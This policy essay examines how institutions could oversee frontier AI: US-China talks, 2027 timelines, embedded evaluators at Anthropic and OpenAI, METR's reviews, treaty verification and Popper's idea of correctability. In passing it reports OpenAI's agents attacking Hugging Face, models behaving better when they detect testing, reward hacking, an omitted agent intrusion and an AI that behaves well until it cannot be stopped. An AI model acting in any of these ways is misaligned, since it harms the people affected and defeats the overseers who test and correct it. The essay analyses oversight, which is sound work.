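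The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents either side must report or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

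Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", but Trump told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on advanced chip sales to China. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

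The Cold War hotline is a fair standard for judging whether such institutions can be built in time. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct line the following June and had it working by the end of August, ten months after the crisis. The AI channel is about ten weeks old, so it is not late yet. But there is no agreed definition of an AI incident, whereas both sides in 1963 knew what a missile launch was.

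### A deadline in 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published forecasts that leave very little time to build such institutions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

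They used several methods, of which these are the main ones.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much research work at Anthropic AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 (median) |

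These methods draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the forecasters more than any other source. They take it to imply that AI progress has been about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. They have not settled why the model was wrong, so the February date, which comes from the same model, deserves particular caution.

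The group's views have also changed a lot in a short time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, moved his forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasts that move this quickly could move back. But the forecasters had a good reason to change their minds, because AI was speeding up research more than they had expected.

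Their own earlier work suggests a slower timeline. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Measured progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which puts the transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July the measured pace was closer to 75 per cent, which would bring superintelligence forward to about the end of 2028.

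Early December 2026 is almost 13 months before the end of 2027 and almost 31 months before the middle of 2029. The next table compares these periods with how long some of the precedents took.

| Precedent | Time taken | Fits before the end of 2027? | Fits before mid-2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce to institute | 7 months | Yes | Yes |
| Cuban missile crisis to working hotline | 10 months | Yes | Yes |
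| Grand Canyon collision to federal aviation law | 26 months | No | Yes |
| Ozone hole to signed protocol | 28 months | No | Yes |
| AI Act proposal to first bans | 46 months | No | No |
| Hiroshima to the IAEA | 12 years | No | No |

If the 2027 forecast is right, governments will mostly have to work with existing institutions. They could give the technical offices more people and more legal power, and agree on what the hotline is for, but a new international inspectorate would not be ready in time. With eighteen more months, a national agency or a first treaty becomes possible if the work starts now and goes about as well as it did with ozone. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effects will take decades, there is time to build most of what reformers want, and building it before anyone knows what it should do might be the greater mistake.

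An institution that missed any of these dates by a year could still matter, because a company with a superhuman AI researcher would still need chips and electricity and would still be subject to a government. The institution would probably have less influence, though, because by then the company might understand its own systems far better than any inspector could.

### Institutions made in weeks

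In most of these cases, few of the people involved were in a hurry. Frightened governments can move much faster. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within ten weeks of the attacks, another law created the Transportation Security Administration, which hired tens of thousands of airport screeners within about a year. Supporters of steering can reasonably say that a serious AI accident would have the same effect, and that estimates based on the AI Act are far too pessimistic.

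The same two cases show how haste can do lasting harm. In 2015 undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results, yet the agency still exists. The PATRIOT Act let the FBI demand business records under a provision due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020. In the meantime the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which the public learned only in 2013. An expiry date gives little protection if legislators are afraid to let a power lapse.

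Speed in a crisis also depends on what people have prepared. Milton Friedman wrote that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." The ozone negotiators had thirteen years of science and a convention to build on. But preparation is not always enough. Baruch had a detailed plan for controlling atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima, and it failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would trust the other to go first.

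Counting on a crisis is also risky. The accident would have to be bad enough to frighten legislators but mild enough to leave them able to respond, and people would have to understand what had happened. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming, but the main federal response was a voluntary accord. Even the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, which embarrassed every government that had relied on the inspectors, took six years to produce better rules.

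The prospect of emergency action is therefore more a reason to prepare now than to wait. Officials can write and test the tripwires, train inspectors, and draft a law that a legislature could pass within weeks. They can also decide calmly which powers should lapse. If every power expired, companies could wait the regulator out. It would make more sense for the power to block a model to expire quickly, because that power could do great harm in the wrong hands, and for inspectors' access to be permanent.

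## Whether anyone can verify that an institution is wise

Before giving a new institution permanent access to AI companies, or the power to block a model, people will want some sign that it will use these powers well. They can look for compliance, which means following its rules, competence, which means doing its job well, or good judgement, which means choosing sensible ends even in situations nobody has met before.

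If an agency must evaluate every new frontier model within 60 days, an auditor can check compliance from the dates in the agency's files. To check competence, the auditor has to know which models were dangerous, including any that the agency approved and nobody happened to misuse. That may take years to learn. Judgement is even harder to check. People who agree on all the facts may disagree about whether to allow a model that could discover new medicines but would also let a government analyse every citizen's messages, so the auditor has no correct answer to compare with the agency's. And an agency that has chosen well so far may choose badly when a later model raises a new kind of question.

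### Evaluators inside AI companies

The most promising new way to check compliance is to embed evaluators in AI companies, the first step of Amodei's plan to slow AI down.

Outsiders used to see mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

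In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access, company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither own shares in a company they assess nor depend on it. OpenAI followed in November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

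| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to a scope agreed in advance |
| Staff and time | Six people | Apollo Research has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) stresses the lack of a veto. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

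At OpenAI, Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because readers who know what an assessor could not see can discount the conclusions accordingly.

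Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody was forcing OpenAI's hand, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. Assessors with a fixed scope can carry out their planned checks but may be unable to follow a surprising clue into another part of the company.

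Both companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

A month before Anthropic's announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

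Money seems a smaller problem than friendship. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's AI. METR had also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its list of updates. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave up its veto voluntarily and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

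### METR's findings about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case for low risk into separate claims that a critic can challenge one at a time. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review.

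Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined these claims in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reassurance will therefore lapse as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

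The second review, in November, covered AI's effect on AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A fact-checker could have passed the public sentence, since it was defensible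 word by word, but only someone with the private version could see that it left a misleading impression.

Five days after this review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it cited its expectations for future models rather than what it had observed. The disclosure cannot be credited entirely to METR, but the timing suggests that outside reviews can have some effect.

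Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it, and it did neither. For METR's longer November assessment of the pace of research, the evaluators saw far more than the October reviewers had, and Anthropic redacted most of their best evidence. The most likely explanation is that the October reviewers had worked only from the Risk Report and knew fewer secrets. If so, giving evaluators more access may leave the public with conclusions it is less able to check.

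METR reduced the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow AI research, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena seems a good way to let somebody outside the industry see the evidence while protecting trade secrets, provided the members of Congress who read it can understand it.

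In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because most of these claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. For example, a company may report good results on alignment tests when its training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

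### Thirty-one warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but they still did not act in time to prevent Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

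The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully grasped how serious the weaknesses were as the bank grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not make sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. They had begun preparing an enforcement agreement in 2022 but had not finished it. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

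The examiners had access, a good deal of expertise and the power to give orders, so better access for AI evaluators would not by itself prevent this kind of failure. METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings. Examiners generally keep theirs confidential, partly because a public warning could start a run, so depositors at Silicon Valley Bank did not know about the 31 warnings. A bad report on an AI company could alarm its customers and shareholders, who might act even if no regulator did. But many of them would lose money if the company slowed down.

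### Checks on other countries

Governments that agree to limit AI would have to check that their rivals comply, even though those rivals have strong reasons to keep secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines how governments could do this for AI that runs on thousands of advanced chips. One possible rule would let a developer deploy a powerful model widely only after an evaluation found the risks to international security manageable.

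The paper identifies six largely independent methods for detecting violations. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat all six to avoid exposure. If each method had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, together they would expose about 95 per cent of violations (1 − 0.6^6). In a country where everyone was too frightened to talk, the three technical methods would still expose about 78 per cent.

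Nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these devices, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments would need safeguards against their abuse. A network that can report what every large group of chips is doing would give great power to whoever controls it. Monitoring may show how much computing power went into a model, but somebody still has to decide whether the model is dangerous, and the two governments would have to accept the same answer.

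### Seventy-three years without a disaster

An overseer that passes every compliance check may still be bad at preventing disasters. A clean record is the obvious evidence of competence, but when disasters are rare, the record must be very long to be good evidence.

Suppose an overseer's yearly risk of catastrophic failure is either 1 per cent or 5 per cent, and nobody knows which. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, so each such year is evidence for the lower figure by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. These factors multiply, so it takes about 73 years without a catastrophe (ln 20 ÷ ln(0.99/0.95)) for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

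| Years without a catastrophe | Evidence for 1% over 5% | Chance of such a record if the risk is 1% | Chance if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 to 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 30 | 3.4 to 1 | 74% | 21% |
| 73 | 20 to 1 | 48% | 2% |

Even a good overseer, with a 1 per cent annual risk, has slightly less than an even chance of getting through 73 years, so more than half of such institutions could never be verified this way. The 20 to 1 ratio also measures only the evidence from the record, so someone who started out thinking the higher risk four times as likely would end up at 5 to 1 in favour of the lower one. After 73 years the overseer would have different staff and be watching a different technology, so its early record would be little evidence of its present competence.

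Near misses give evidence much faster because they are more common. If they happen ten times as often as catastrophes, the yearly chance of a near miss is 10 per cent for the safer overseer and 50 per cent for the other, and just over five years without one gives the same 20 to 1. Aviation learned a great deal from pilots' confidential reports of near misses. But the method fails if people hide their near misses, since the least honest institution would then look the safest. This is a practical worry, because OpenAI left one of its agents' intrusions off a published list of incidents.

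### What forecasting scores can show

Another way to test competence is to ask an institution for forecasts and score them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this with 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average they did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones.

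Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, his team found volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, who did much better than most people and continued to do so from year to year. Practice, training and teamwork all helped. So forecasting skill exists, and an institution can find people who have it and train them.

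A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If an agency made a hundred forecasts a year about things like test results, rates of fraud or the abilities of the next model, its score would soon show whether it was habitually overconfident.

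The score is almost useless for the rare disasters that matter most. If the true yearly risk is 1 per cent, a forecaster who always says 1 per cent will average a score of 0.0099, and one who always says 5 per cent will average 0.0115. Chance would hide such a small difference for decades, much as it does with the clean record.

A good record on one kind of question may also not carry over to another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked superforecasters and specialists about long-term dangers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did it in July 2025. This is only one question, but the superforecasters were further from the truth despite having the best general records. The two groups' estimates of the risk that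 AI will cause human extinction by 2100 also differed about eightfold, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

Accurate forecasts don't guarantee good decisions. Bank examiners can foresee a bank's troubles and still fail to act. A forecaster can estimate how many lives would be saved or lost by a delay, but nobody can score the choice between safety and speed when people disagree about how much each is worth. Good forecasting scores are therefore a much stronger reason to let an institution advise on consequences than to let it choose goals.

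### Who guards the guardians

Every check described so far relies on another person or institution that someone has to check in turn. If METR watches Anthropic, someone has to watch METR. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the same problem about the men a jealous husband hires to watch his wife, asking who would guard the guards.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz titled his 2007 Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He had helped found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result. He pointed out that rule designers tend to picture a game in which everybody makes only legal moves, but in the true game players can also cheat, offer bribes or ignore orders. Enforcers are players too, so they need some reason to enforce the rules. If that reason is a second set of enforcers, those enforcers need a reason as well.

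Hurwicz answered that the chain can end with people who are willing to enforce the rules even though nobody is guarding them, for example because of their own ethical standards. He did not assume that everyone is like this, but a society needs enough such people in positions where they can discover violations and act on them.

A good argument for showing evidence to many people is that it raises the chance that someone will report a serious violation. Suppose each person who sees a violation has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it whatever the consequences, independently of the others. If six people see it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9^6). With thirty people it is about 96 per cent. The benefit is smaller if they all fear the same employer, and reports only help if someone with the power to act listens. OpenAI's employees warned about poor monitoring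 before the July attack, but the managers who received the warnings wanted to meet the release schedule.

Extra AI reviewers do less to solve the problem. A thousand copies of one model may all have the same fault, so they are closer to one reviewer than to a thousand. Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment might catch mistakes that people missed, but it can hardly be the final check when the assessment is about whether models like Claude are trustworthy.

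### Popper's question

Hurwicz shows how people might enforce rules on the guardians, but honest guardians can still choose foolish ends. Popper proposed that people stop trying to identify the wise in advance. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. People tend to answer "the best" or "the wisest", and then forget to plan for rulers who are neither. Popper wanted them to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. He valued democracy chiefly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed, and did not think that majorities are always right.

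On this view, the thing to verify is correctability. That is much easier than verifying wisdom, because most of the questions are about facts that people can look up or test:

- Who can remove the institution's leaders, and has anyone ever done it?
- Who outside can see its mistakes?
- How long does it take to reverse a decision after somebody notices the error?
- Which of its powers lapse unless others agree to renew them?

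The answers must come from practice as well as documents. OpenAI's board had clear legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, yet he was back within five days. Anthropic's trust has never had a public dispute with the founders. In June the Commerce Department let Anthropic's two models return after 19 days, but that was the officials' choice, and Anthropic had few ways to force it.

People can also test an institution deliberately. Undercover testers showed in a few weeks how badly American airport screeners performed. An AI agency could have outsiders submit models with known faults, then measure how long its staff take to find the faults. It could also practise withdrawing an approval. Each trial would add evidence, so nobody would have to wait 73 years for it.

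Correctability has drawbacks. An institution that outsiders can easily overrule is open to pressure from industry or an impatient government, which is why legislatures make central banks hard to overrule from day to day. Critics also need some judgement to recognise a mistake. This is often easier than choosing correctly beforehand, because they can see some of the results. But a public that cannot understand what an agency or an AI system is doing may not know that anything has gone wrong. METR cannot give orders, but its reviews are useful because they help outsiders see more.

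### When a mistake cannot be undone

Popper's method depends on people surviving their mistakes and being able to correct them. Tegmark and Bostrom worry about mistakes that people couldn't survive or couldn't correct. If even a few mistakes are like this, a wiser institution that nobody can correct might be a better choice than a correctable one.

Suppose a wise ruler whom nobody can overrule makes the wrong choice 2 per cent of the time. An ordinary institution does so 10 per cent of the time, but people correct nine in ten of its reversible errors. If all its errors are reversible, only 1 per cent of its choices end in lasting error. If a share *s* of its errors is irreversible, the rate of lasting error is 10% × (*s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*)), which is below the ruler's 2 per cent as long as *s* is less than one-ninth. This threshold assumes that all lasting errors are equally bad, and it is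 lower if the irreversible ones are much worse. The comparison also assumes the ruler's 2 per cent error rate, which nobody has a good way of establishing beforehand.

People can often make *s* smaller. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall the weights once strangers have copied them, so a developer could start with a few users on its own servers and publish the weights much later, if at all. Regulators could also make it easy to pause an irreversible step briefly and hard to approve one. In the earlier example, a rule that let any one of three regulators block a product also stopped about 27 per cent of the harmless ones. If a block lapsed after 30 days unless two of the three renewed it, many of those harmless products would be delayed by only a month.

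Waiting can do permanent harm too. People may die of diseases that a delayed model would have helped cure, and a careful country may lose its lead to a reckless one. A worldwide ban could become impossible to lift if the body enforcing it came to depend on it. An emergency power to stop AI should therefore have to pass the same tests of correctability as AI companies.

The hardest case for Popper is an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because until then people would have no visible errors to correct and no near misses to count. This possibility is hard to dismiss, since Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Until better methods exist, anyone who wants to give an AI system power they could not take back will have to rely on someone's judgement that it is safe, and none of the checks described here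 can show in advance that the judgement is sound.
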